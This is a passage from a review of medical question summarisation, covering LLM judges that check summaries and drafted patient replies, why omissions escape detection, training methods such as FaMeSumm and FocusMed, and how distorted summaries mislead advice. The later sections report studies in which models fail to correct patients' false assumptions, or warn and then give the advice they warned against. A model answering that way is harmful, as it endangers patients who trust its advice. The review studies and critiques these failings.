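The first term in the brackets penalises finding damage in the clean version, the second misjudging the damaged version, and the third misjudging the gap between the two. The three terms add up to at most 6, which happens when a fully damaged text gets an estimate of 0 and its clean version gets 1. Aali and colleagues kept the pairs that scored at least 0.9 and fine-tuned other models to reproduce the validator's estimates. They started with 2,000 examples, a quarter of them patients' questions from MeQSum, and 1,131 passed the filter.

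This filter lets some rating errors through. Suppose the intended damage is 0.67, and the validator correctly rates the clean version 0 but rates the damaged one 0.33, one step too low. The sum is about 0.22 and the score is 0.96, so the filter keeps the pair, with the milder rating as the answer to learn. An expert must review a text rated 0.67, but review is optional at 0.33. If the validator's rating of the damaged version is two steps off, the score is 0.85 and the filter removes the pair.

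Aali and colleagues tested the models against the doctors' grades in two ways. The harder test required the exact risk level, and its F1 is the average over the four levels. The easier test required only a label of safe (levels 1 and 2) or unsafe (levels 3 and 4), and it pooled question summaries with the five other kinds of text.

| Model | Exact level, question summaries: before → after training | Safe or unsafe, all six tasks: before → after training |
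|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 → 0.262 | 0.153 → 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.285 → 0.372 | 0.688 → 0.804 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.299 → 0.374 | 0.800 → 0.823 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.352 → 0.308 | 0.809 → 0.855 |
| GPT-4o | 0.360 → 0.361 | 0.858 → 0.849 |

On question summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.36, not far above the roughly 0.24 expected from picking one of the four levels at random, and training did not help it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 0.413, with no special training. No judge could do very well on this task, because the doctors agreed least about question summaries.

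The pooled results are much better, but they don't measure how well a judge separates safe from unsafe question summaries. Aali and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of unsafe texts that a model catches, but their accuracy and F1 figures are consistent only if the scores treat safe texts, 56% of the total, as the class to detect. A model that approved every text would then have an F1 score of 0.71, which is the baseline for comparison. On this reading, GPT-4o caught 91% of unsafe texts after training, up from 86%, but it also wrongly flagged 21% of safe texts, up from 17%.

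Aali and colleagues also report that the trained GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single doctor. That comparison used 90 texts, only 15 of them question summaries.

In one example, before training, GPT-4o found no errors in the summary about "managing copper levels". After training, it identified the missing doses and the missing chemotherapy drug, which the doctor had also noted. It still did not note that the copper was too low.

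### A checker for reply drafts

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on AI-written replies to patients at Stanford. The study is closely related to work on summaries, which it did not test, because a reply can also misread the patient's question. The 59 error codes it developed include "Misinterpretation of Clinical Query".

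Their basic checker reads the patient's message, the draft and information from the patient's record. It checks whether the draft contains an error and, if so, assigns codes from the list. The second version also receives up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians sent, as examples of how the clinic usually answers.

Chen and colleagues ran both versions of the checker on 1,570 messages. The basic version flagged 350 drafts, and the version with past replies flagged 307. Misreading the patient's query made up 6.3% of the basic version's flags and 7.4% of the other version's. The checkers assigned these labels themselves, so the percentages don't measure how often drafts misread the patient.

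A physician then read 100 of the messages and drafts and found errors in 57. The basic checker had flagged 43 of the 100, and the version with past replies had flagged 36. The researchers chose the sample so that about half the messages had an automatic flag, compared with roughly a fifth of the full set, so 57% is not a normal error rate.

Even if every flag was right, the basic checker missed at least 14 of the 57 faulty drafts and the checker given past replies missed at least 21, so their detection rates were at most 75% and 63%. A clinic that used the second checker and reviewed only flagged drafts would have missed more than a third of the faulty ones. The second checker flagged fewer drafts, but its error codes were more accurate. The share of the physician's codes that the checker also assigned rose from 29% to 58% with past replies, and the share of its own codes that were right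 rose from 23% to 44%.

Both checkers had the patient's full message. A judge that received only a short question could not detect that it misrepresents the patient.

### Why omissions get through

Most checks against the source test whether the source supports what the summary says. The summary "Can an older woman take vitamin K tablets?" passes such a test because the message supports every word, and the test does not detect that the warfarin is missing. Leaving out a detail can even raise the score, since it removes a claim that might have failed.

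This gap is serious if omissions are the more common error. *OmitEHR* cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations (statements the record did not support).

An LLM judge could in principle look for both, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that it rarely succeeds with omissions. They studied notes that AI tools write from recorded consultations. They took notes they had checked against the transcript and removed one fact in 293 cases and added or altered one in 202. They measured how often a judge rated the changed note below the original, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of a judge built on a GPT model scored between 79% and 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on missing ones.

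In practice, the judge has no intact copy to compare with. The version that had done best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 6.5% of the complete ones. Some judges that answered yes or no on completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes changed how many notes the judge flagged, but did not make it much better at identifying the ones with omissions.

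The judge in these tests was not given room to reason before answering, so the results may underrate current models. A Gemini judge did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 4% of the complete ones. The researchers' own commercial judge did no better than the rest on omissions.

The results for chatbot answers are similar. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models, including GPT-5 Mini, could judge whether answers to medical questions left out something important. Their AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen complete answer above an incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

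GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons given when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, and rated them as fully agreeing on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case about lifting weights in pregnancy, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A tool that rewrote the answer to fix what the judge flagged would have left the clinician's concern unaddressed.

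Omissions are harder to find in a chatbot's answer than in a summary of a patient's question, because the missing advice may come from anywhere in medicine, while a summary can omit only what is in the patient's message.

### When the judge finds what people missed

Automatic checks can also score low because the human labels are incomplete. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied false or misleading statements in chatbot answers, which concerns medical correctness more than faithfulness. A GPT-5 judge looked for errors in sections of text that people had already labelled. When the researchers scored it only against sections where all the labellers agreed, 2% of its flags counted as correct.

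Medical experts then reviewed the disputed sections and confirmed most of the judge's flags. Against the revised labels, 90% of the judge's flags were correct, and the judge found 71% of the errors, compared with 21% for an individual human labeller. In new runs whose flags were not used to revise the labels, GPT-5 found 67% of the errors and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59%. The experts saw the judge's comments before giving their final answer, which may have swayed some of them, but they had already called most of the sections wrong before reading any.

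Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, one of the two datasets that DeLucia and colleagues used. Experts confirmed 78% of the errors that the judge found but that were missing from the original labels. These were mostly false or unclear statements, but clinicians could have overlooked omissions in MedExpert too. If so, some of the false alarms that DeLucia and colleagues counted were real errors.

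### Checking in the other direction

A check for omissions has to start with the patient's message. It needs to list the facts in the message, have some way to decide which ones matter for the answer, and search the summary for each of those. Fox and colleagues found that a list helps because it replaces a vague question about whether anything is missing with a series of specific ones. For example, a judge can look for "takes warfarin" in the summary.

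Listing the facts in a consultation is not enough to find omissions reliably. A simple version extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because a sensible note leaves out some of what a patient mentions. A more careful version removed weak and duplicate facts, graded the rest by severity, and used those grades to decide what to flag. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to list the facts and check each one, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both clearly improved on the simple version, but the researchers set both cut-offs after seeing the data, and even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions.

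The hardest part of automatic checking is deciding which facts matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details without guidance, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). With written rules, kappa was 0.66, but for a different pair of models.

*OmitEHR* defines important information by what clinicians included in past summaries. It uses a model trained on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would include in their own summary. For each new AI-written summary, the system selects the 100 sentences most likely to belong there, and an LLM judge checks whether the summary covers them. On average, at least one of the two reviewing clinicians confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini judged importance instead. The check took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary.

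None of these 2026 studies tested question summaries. Listing the facts in a 60-word message should be easy, but a ten-word summary has to omit most of them, so a check would depend almost entirely on how well it ranks them by importance. Copying *OmitEHR*'s method would also reproduce the habits of whoever wrote the training summaries. A model trained on MeQSum's search-style summaries would treat much of a patient's history as unimportant, and would not warn a clinician who needed that history when a summary left it out.

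Liu and colleagues' coverage score checks question summaries in this direction, but it doesn't rank the facts. Their system writes four candidate summaries and picks the one with the highest weighted total score. For MeQSum, the weights are 0.3 for faithfulness, 0.4 for conciseness and 0.3 for coverage. If adding a drug's name raised coverage by 0.1 and lowered conciseness by 0.1, the system would choose the summary without the name.

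## Experiments on training models to summarise more faithfully

Because automatic checks miss many errors, researchers have tried to train models to make fewer of them. Most experiments on question summaries used small models and measured the results with automatic scores, which agree poorly with doctors' judgements. The studies in which people with medical training counted the errors after different kinds of training used hospital text, not patients' questions.

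### Why imitating references goes wrong

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L_CE = −Σ log p(wₜ | message, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is word t of the reference summary, and p is the probability the model assigns to that word, given the message and the reference's earlier words. The loss falls as the reference words become more probable. Every word counts equally, so a model can lower the loss by learning common openings such as "What are the treatments for" without learning to pick out what the patient asked. The loss does not measure whether the message supports the summary.

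Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Question Summarization with Entity-driven Contrastive Learning*, give an example from MeQSum. Someone with symptoms of shingles but no rash asked whether it was too late to get the vaccine. BART, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, summarised the question as "What are the symptoms of shingles?"

The reference summaries can also teach a model to add information. One MeQSum reference changed "diabetes and neuropathy" to "diabetic neuropathy", and a model trained on it learns to add causal links that the patient didn't state. Wei and colleagues put the phrase overlap between MeQSum's messages and its references at only 68%. Much of the rest is probably harmless translation from everyday words into medical ones, but the training loss also rewards a model for reproducing unsupported additions.

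In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two senior medical students check 100 discharge summaries that doctors had written for patients against the hospital notes that a model would receive. They found 286 statements that were wrong or that the notes did not support. Many were probably true, since the doctors knew things that the notes left out. A model trained on these pairs of notes and summaries sees only the notes, so it learns to make up similar details.

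The researchers then removed or replaced the 286 statements and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on each version. In 20 new summaries, the model averaged 2.60 such errors per summary after training on the originals and 1.55 after training on the cleaned text. One summary from the model trained on the originals included an instruction to increase the diabetes drug metformin to 1000 mg twice a day, a dose that the notes did not support. Cleaning did not reduce omissions, and about 3.7 key facts were missing per summary with either version.

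Fine-tuning a newer model on human-written summaries can make it less faithful. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on clinician-written discharge summaries. Clinicians counted 29 unsupported or contradicted statements in the model's summaries when it was only prompted, and 57 after fine-tuning. Unsupported drugs rose from 1 to 8 and unsupported procedures from 2 to 11. The clinicians also rated the fine-tuned model's writing as more fluent.

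### FaMeSumm: training on faithful and unfaithful examples

Zhang and colleagues' method, FaMeSumm, adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first term needs two sets of summaries, which a program builds for every training message: a faithful set, P, and an unfaithful set, N.

A reference summary goes into P only if all its medical terms appear in the message. Otherwise it goes into N. The program also copies sentences from the message into P, preferably ones that share a medical term with the reference summary. It sometimes paraphrases these sentences by translating them into German and back.

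It fills N mainly by introducing errors into reference summaries. In the invented example about warfarin and vitamin K, the reference might be "Can a 71-year-old woman on warfarin also take vitamin K tablets?"

| Change | Unfaithful version |
|---|---|
| Replace a medical term | Can a 71-year-old woman on **insulin** also take vitamin K tablets? |
| Add a medical term at the start or end | Can a 71-year-old woman on warfarin also take vitamin K tablets **asthma**? |
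| Change a number | Can a **17**-year-old woman on warfarin also take vitamin K tablets? |
| Swap two terms | Can a 71-year-old woman on **vitamin K** also take **warfarin** tablets? |
| Invert the logic | "Tests cannot detect the disease" becomes "Tests **can** detect the disease" |

Zhang and colleagues inverted the logic only in the Chinese medical conversations, where they had seen more negation errors. The model for English health questions was therefore not trained on examples with a missing or added "not".

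The contrastive loss pulls the faithful examples together and pushes the unfaithful ones away:

L_CL = −(1/M) Σ log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(hᵢ, hₖ)/τ) ]

The outer sum runs over pairs of different summaries i and j in P, and M is the number of such pairs. The inner sum runs over every summary k in P or N except i. Each h is a vector representing one summary, calculated by averaging the model's final-layer outputs over the summary's words. Cos is cosine similarity, which BERTScore also uses. The temperature, τ, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

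Suppose τ is 0.1, two faithful summaries have a similarity of 0.8, and two unfaithful summaries have similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 to the first faithful one. The fraction in the brackets is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁷ + e⁶), or 0.67, and the loss for this faithful pair is 0.41. If training lowers the unfaithful summaries' similarities to 0.3 and 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss drops to 0.01.

This term does little to prevent omissions. The copied sentence "A neighbour says vitamin K tablets thin the blood too" could go into P as a faithful example, even though it omits both the warfarin and the question.

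The second addition, the medical-term loss, makes the reference's medical vocabulary more probable:

L_MKI = −b · p

The vector b counts, for each word in the model's vocabulary, how often the word occurs in the reference as a medical term, as one of the two words before a medical term, or as a negative such as "not". In the warfarin example, "warfarin", "vitamin" and "K" each count once, and so do "woman", "on", "also" and "take". The vector p holds the model's raw score for each vocabulary word, averaged over all positions in the reference. The dot product b · p is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Because p is an average over positions, this loss rewards the model for using the right words but not for connecting them correctly.

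The combined objective is:

L = λ_CL · L_CL + λ_MKI · L_MKI + L_CE

The two λs set the weight of each addition. The losses can conflict when a reference contains a drug that the message never mentions. The contrastive loss then treats that reference as unfaithful, while the other two losses still train the model to write the drug's name. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this tension between their two additions.

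The researchers tested four base models on 100 health questions. Concept F1 measures how well the medical terms in a model's summary match those in the reference summary.

| Base model | SummaC: before → after | FaR: before → after | Concept F1: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 0.428 → 0.440 | 0.319 → 0.349 | 26.2 → 30.9 |
| BART | 0.406 → 0.464 | 0.330 → 0.323 | 30.0 → 40.4 |
| T5 | 0.413 → 0.434 | 0.324 → 0.347 | 27.4 → 32.8 |
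| BioBART | 0.481 → 0.474 | 0.349 → 0.360 | 30.2 → 33.3 |

Only Concept F1 improved clearly for every model, and the medical-term loss directly trains the model to use the words that Concept F1 counts. The SummaC gains were smaller and less consistent. The doctors accepted slightly more of PEGASUS's summaries after the training, but that could be chance.

Checking the references seems worthwhile. When the researchers put every reference into P, PEGASUS's SummaC score fell to 0.414, below its score without FaMeSumm. Its ROUGE-1 score was slightly higher, however, so a developer who looked only at ROUGE would have skipped the check.

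### Swapping only the question focus

Two related methods build their unfaithful examples around the question focus. *Focus-Driven Contrastive Learning for Medical Question Summarization* (2022) describes QFCL, which treats phrases shared by the message and the reference as the focus and replaces them with others, such as "breast cancer" with "diabetes". Wei and colleagues argue that shared phrases are often missing or irrelevant, so their method, ECL, replaces the medical terms in the reference instead. On the shingles message, QFCL produced a question about treatments, while ECL correctly asked whether it was too late for the vaccine.

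On MeQSum as a whole, Wei and colleagues report that ROUGE-1 rose from 46.17 with BART to 52.85 with ECL. But the share of medical terms in the reference summaries that also appeared in the generated summaries rose only from 45.05% to 46.29%. Some of the missing terms may have appeared as synonyms, but a method designed to protect medical terms should have raised that share by more.

Even the ROUGE gain may be due in large part to how the models were compared. Wei and colleagues took BART's score from an earlier paper, and MeQSum has no fixed division into training and test questions. When Liu and colleagues ran both models themselves, ECL's lead in ROUGE-L was 1.1 points, compared with 6.7 in the original study. The SummaC scores were almost identical, at 0.392 for BART and 0.393 for ECL.

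### Abrar and colleagues: choosing sentences, then summaries

Abrar and colleagues shorten the patient's message before the model summarises it. A program marks medical terms (medical entity recognition) and negations, then uses TextRank to select sentences. TextRank treats sentences as points in a network, links those with similar wording, and ranks a sentence highly if other highly ranked sentences link to it. The program keeps sentences that contain medical terms and words related to the question.

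This carries a risk for short messages. In the warfarin example, the request is "Could she take those as well?", which contains no medical term. If the program dropped it, the model would have to guess what the writer wanted.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the selected sentences and the reference summaries. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. In the last version, the model writes three summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest ROUGE-1 or SummaC score.

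| Version | MeQSum: ROUGE-1 | MeQSum: SummaC | MeQSum: AlignScore | Bangla: ROUGE-1 | Bangla: SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no fine-tuning | 21.97 | 0.28 | 21.80 | 19.10 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned | 44.23 | 0.31 | 38.45 | 28.24 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned with TextRank | 47.07 | 0.37 | 45.65 | 30.71 | 0.28 |
| Best of three by ROUGE-1 | 50.50 | 0.40 | 39.24 | 32.35 | 0.29 |
| Best of three by SummaC | 48.27 | 0.57 | 45.91 | 30.92 | 0.32 |

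Choosing by SummaC raised the average SummaC score on MeQSum from 0.37 to 0.57, but AlignScore, which also compares the summary with the message, rose only from 45.65 to 45.91 on a scale of 100. Most of the apparent gain in faithfulness was therefore limited to the score used for choosing.

Chance alone can produce such a gain. Even if three summaries are equally faithful and their scores vary at random, keeping the highest-scoring one raises the average score, by about 0.85 standard deviations when the scores follow a bell curve. A standard deviation of 0.24 would explain the whole gain. Abrar and colleagues don't report the standard deviation, and AlignScore is an imperfect check, so some of the gain could still be real. The Bangla test can't be used to find out because it has no AlignScore results.

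Selecting by ROUGE-1 would not work in a clinic because new messages have no reference summary. It also lowered AlignScore by more than six points. The TextRank step is more convincing because it improved all three MeQSum scores without using any of them for selection.

The evidence that the system beat earlier ones is weak. The researchers' comparison pairs its ROUGE score from one way of choosing with its SummaC score from the other, so no single version achieved both. The FaMeSumm scores in the same comparison come from a different set of questions, MEDIQA 2021. Scores can differ widely between question sets. Liu and colleagues found that BART scored 0.293 on ROUGE-L for MEDIQA and 0.502 for MeQSum.

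### FocusMed: naming the focus first

Liu and colleagues have one model write down the question focus before another summarises the message. They prompt the first model for at most two drugs and two symptoms, with reasons. A program then compares the key phrases in its answer with the noun phrases in the message. If a phrase has no close match, the first model has to try again. The researchers add the accepted focus to the message and fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B or LLaMA3.1-8B on the result.

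The researchers try every pairing of the two models across the two steps, which gives four candidate summaries. To score faithfulness, DeepSeek-R1 breaks each summary into its smallest factual statements and checks which of them the message supports. A summary with four statements, one of them invented, scores 0.75. The researchers choose between the candidates using a weighted total of several scores. They tuned the weights separately for each dataset, so faithfulness has a weight of 0.6 on MEDIQA but only 0.3 on MeQSum.

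| Version, tested on MEDIQA | ROUGE-L | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B, fine-tuned in the ordinary way | 0.339 | 0.526 |
| With the focus added | 0.364 | 0.577 |
| With the focus added and the best of four chosen | 0.386 | 0.603 |

This system did not use SummaC to choose among candidate summaries, so the rise in its SummaC score is better evidence of faithfulness than the rise in Abrar and colleagues' study. About two thirds of the rise came from adding the focus. The elaborate selection formula contributed little, since simply having a language model pick the best candidate gave a SummaC score of 0.596. The full system beat the best earlier ROUGE-L results by 7.3 points on MEDIQA and 6.7 on MeQSum. No doctors checked whether the summaries contained fewer invented details.

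One patient asked whether gadolinium toxicity was connected with multiple chemical sensitivity. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a question about the causes of the sensitivity, while FocusMed kept the connection. In another case, the reference asked about flu-like symptoms "lasting longer than 13 days", but FocusMed's summary described them only as prolonged. Liu and colleagues attribute this to language models' poor handling of numbers. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it requests drugs and symptoms but not durations, ages or doses. The limit of two drugs could also cause omissions. For the patient who listed trihexyphenidyl, thorazine and cocaine, the focus would have to leave one out, although the model would still receive the full message.

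### Whether this matters for newer models

Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B scored 0.339 in ROUGE-L, while GPT-4o, a much larger model that they only prompted, scored 0.316. They conclude that fine-tuning may be more effective than using a larger model. But summaries score higher on ROUGE when they match the reference writers' style, which fine-tuning teaches, and the study did not report a faithfulness score for GPT-4o.

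For the 2026 ArchEHR-QA competition, Hosen and colleagues tested prompting on a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its AlignScore on the 20 development questions from 12.8 to 23.1. Its score on MEDCON, which compares medical concepts with those in the reference, rose from 9.2 to 17.2. Their system won the competition on overall score, but its MEDCON score there was 18.7, while two lower-ranked teams scored 27.9 and 25.6.

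*BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts. Adding many rules sometimes led the models to break them or omit key terms. Prompts that had a model extract the important phrases before writing the question did better, which fits the FocusMed result. But the team's Claude Sonnet 4.5 entry came thirteenth, scoring 19.0 against a median of 25.6, and GPT-5.2 scored 16.6 with a different prompt. One output began "Why is he not eatin feeling weak and shakey loosin weight", because the prompt prohibited correcting spelling. That question is clumsy but close to what the patient wrote, so a low score in this competition doesn't necessarily mean a summary is unfaithful.

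Flawed examples may affect prompted models too. In the hospital study by Hegselmann and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 0.70 errors per summary when prompted with five original examples, 0.40 with five cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. The differences are small and each group had only 20 summaries, but developers should still check reference summaries before putting them in a prompt.

Another approach is to train a model on corrections of its own output. Seethakantha and colleagues used an automatic detector to flag unsupported statements in discharge summaries, had the model revise them, and repeated the process. This cut the error count for Llama-3.1-8B from 29 to 22, while revision without a detector left 31 errors. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the revised version more probable relative to the original, and the count fell to 15. The number of contradictions stayed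 at 8, so all of the improvement was in unsupported statements.

GPT-5, which was prompted but not trained, made 36 errors on the same task, so a larger and newer model is not automatically more faithful. However, the clinicians rated its summaries as more relevant than those of the prompted Llama model, and a fuller summary has more room for error. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, made only 15 errors before training and 13 after.

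Other attempts to reduce errors when summaries are generated have had mixed results. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) added retrieval from a medical knowledge graph to three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, for summaries of clinical trials. The automatic faithfulness score rose by only 0.013. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) found that instructions to stay close to menstrual health records improved agreement with the records in three models, particularly in preserving uncertainty. The instructions reduced omissions in only some models and made the summaries harder to read.

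The small-model methods are still useful where privacy rules prevent a clinic from sending patients' messages to an outside company. Jonker and colleagues note that a locally run model may then be the only option. A clinic that uses a commercial model usually can't apply FaMeSumm's losses, which require access to the model's internal outputs and parameters. It can still have the model list the important details first and remove unsupported statements from the examples. How much either step would reduce errors in question summaries from the latest models is unknown, because none of these studies had doctors count such errors with and without that step.

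## How a distorted question leads to misleading advice

A bad summary can lead to bad advice in different ways, depending on who or what uses it. A search system can retrieve pages on the wrong topic. A language model can correctly answer a question the patient didn't ask. A clinician can form a first impression from the summary and then skim or skip the patient's message.

### A question that loses the patient's age

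In Zhang and colleagues' study, the reference summary of one message is "What can I give my 8-month-old for constant vomiting?" The model summarized the same message as "What are the treatments for vomiting?" The model's version would be a reasonable question from an adult with a stomach bug, and it contains no false statement.

The usual advice for that adult is to rest, sip water and perhaps ask a pharmacist about an anti-sickness medicine. For a vomiting baby, standard paediatric advice is normally to keep giving breast milk or formula, in smaller amounts and more often. The baby may also need an oral rehydration solution, which replaces salts as well as water. Too much plain water can dangerously dilute a baby's blood. Some adult medicines are also unsafe at this age, including promethazine, a common anti-sickness drug that can fatally slow the breathing of children under two.

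The baby's age also affects how soon to see a doctor. Babies dehydrate quickly, so constant vomiting at eight months needs medical attention much sooner than it would in a healthy adult. It can also be a sign of intussusception, a condition mostly affecting babies and toddlers in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The model also dropped the word "constant," so nothing in its summary points to an urgent problem.

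A search with this summary would probably bring up general pages about vomiting, and the parent might notice they were not about babies. The parent would have less reason to doubt a chatbot's answer, because they had given the baby's age and could reasonably assume the answer was meant for a baby. In a clinic's inbox, a request about "treatments for vomiting" could wait behind others that looked more urgent.

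Zhang and colleagues did not test what advice either version would produce. Most experiments on the subject deliberately change questions, or use ones that already contain a false assumption, instead of using a summariser's real mistakes. None followed patients, so they measured changes in advice rather than harm.

### Searching with a shorter question

Shortening a question often helps a search. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman tested this on 104 questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Their system searched 47,527 question-and-answer pairs from US government health websites for similar questions and returned the matching answers. They searched with each original message, a paraphrase that kept most of its details, and a short summary by a doctor. A doctor graded the results.

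| Search text | Average score of the first answer (0 to 3) | Questions whose first answer was at least partly correct | Questions with a correct answer in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.711 | 20 | 51 |
| Paraphrase | 0.913 | 25 | 56 |
| Doctor's summary | 1.125 | 33 | 64 |

One person with coeliac disease asked whether tablets of zolmitriptan, a migraine drug, contained gluten. A search using the original message returned ten results, all about coeliac disease, and none answered the question. A search using the summary, "Do Zolmitriptan 5mg tablets contain gluten?", found correct answers. The summary could safely omit the diagnosis because the tablets' ingredients are the same for everyone. In the vomiting question, however, leaving out the baby's age changes which pages are useful, so a summariser has to work out how each detail affects the answer.

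A doctor wrote those summaries, so the experiment shows how much good summaries can improve a search. Basu and colleagues also ran their 30-question search test with summaries by ten models. The average score of the first result rose with every model, from 0.73 for the original messages to between 0.83 and 1.07. But the number of questions with at least one correct result rose with only three models, stayed at 18 with three, and fell to 17 with four. Their conclusion that summaries consistently outperformed the original questions is therefore too strong.

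The choice of summariser mattered more when a small language model graded the results for about 50 questions. Summaries by PEGASUS lowered the average score of the first result from 0.96 to 0.72, while those by DeepSeek 7B raised it to 1.42. These summaries are real model output, including any errors, and so are the short questions that Hosen and colleagues' competition system used to search hospital notes. But Basu and colleagues did not check whether the failed searches were the ones that used unfaithful summaries. A search with a faithful summary can also fail if the summary uses different words from the page that holds the answer.

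### A correct answer to the wrong question

Suppose a model receives the summary "What are the treatments for vomiting?" and replies that promethazine is one of them. The reply fits the summary, and a fact-checker who compares it with a medical textbook will find it correct. The checker can find the mistake only by comparing the reply with the parent's message, just as the Stanford checkers could flag misread queries only because they had the full message.

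A true answer can also mislead someone by leaving out their circumstances. In one message in Basu and colleagues' dataset, a person who was very afraid of diabetes asked whether they had it. They were occasionally thirsty, sometimes tired but sleeping only about five hours a night, and went to the bathroom seven to nine times a day. The reference summary is "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" An accurate reply to that question would list thirst, tiredness and frequent urination. The person wanted to know whether their own mild symptoms meant anything, but they could recognise all three in the list and become more frightened.

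Doctors can rate a model's answers highly even if the model often fails to correct patients' misunderstandings. In *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three cancer specialists scored answers to 25 real questions from a cancer charity's website. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the charity's social workers. But the specialists noticed that models often did not correct a false belief in the question. In one case, friends had told the family of a 70-year-old woman that her lymphoma was too advanced to treat. The model described end-of-life care and did not mention that doctors can sometimes cure advanced lymphoma.

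The researchers then built a set of 585 questions with false assumptions. GPT-4-Turbo fully corrected the assumptions in 15.4% of them, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so in 27.2%. These rates are low partly because language models wrote nearly all the questions and the researchers kept the ones that a model had failed on. The models are also old now.

Newer models notice more false assumptions but often go along with them anyway. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit medical forum to which a clinician had replied by correcting the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. They gave 100 of these to five models. GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample its grades matched physicians' grades 93% of the time.

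| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave advice that accepted one | Gave such advice even with a list of the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 74 | 39 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 74 | 40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72 | 80 | 49 |

Many answers appear in both of the first two columns because the model gave a warning and then the advice it had warned against. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to go to an emergency department, since a foot infection can quickly become serious in someone with diabetes. GPT-5 partly told her this, then explained how to approach the splinter. Giving the models relevant medical passages did not solve the problem. With five passages per question, GPT-5 corrected an assumption in 75 cases,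 down from 88 without them, and still accepted an assumption in 67 cases.

These models received the patient's whole message. If a summariser had reduced it to "How do I remove a splinter from my toe?", the answering model would have had no information about the insulin or the redness, and little basis for warning her. Sambara and colleagues did not test summaries, but summaries that drop such details would probably raise the rate of unsafe advice.

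Part of the study's method could help catch answers to the wrong question. To find suitable cases, the study used GPT-5 to identify the question each clinician's reply answered and compare it with a one-sentence summary GPT-5 had written of the patient's message. A physician found mistakes in 7 of 300 pairs that GPT-5 had flagged, and one missed case among 60 that it had not. A developer could run a similar check on a chatbot's answers, but it would have to use the patient's full message, because an error in the summary could hide a mismatch.

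### Changes in wording and missing details

Summarising also changes how a message sounds. A summariser corrects the spelling, removes the emotion and often drops the patient's sex. The advice should stay the same if the medical facts do, but Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues found in *The Medium is the Message* (2025) that it often changes.

Gourabathina and colleagues made nine kinds of change to patients' messages, including typos, extra spaces, capital letters, more hesitant or more expressive language, and the removal of the patient's sex. The messages came from a Reddit forum and from a set of cancer cases written partly by GPT-4. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. Because a model can give different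 answers to the same message, they counted only the changes in advice beyond those that appeared when they ran the original message again.

The advice on managing at home changed in an extra 5.4% of cases when the question used capital letters and an extra 12.9% when it used expressive language. Removing the patient's sex changed the advice in an extra 7.4%, although the researchers had excluded every case in which sex should matter. Compared with clinicians' judgments, models wrongly told between 1.8% and 5.9% more patients to manage at home. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer checking only accuracy would have missed the shift towards too little care.

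Most of these changes add noise and emotion, whereas a summariser removes them, and its tidier wording might make advice steadier. The study shows that models react to wording that shouldn't matter. Losing the baby's age is a different problem, because even a perfectly consistent model should give different advice when the age is missing.

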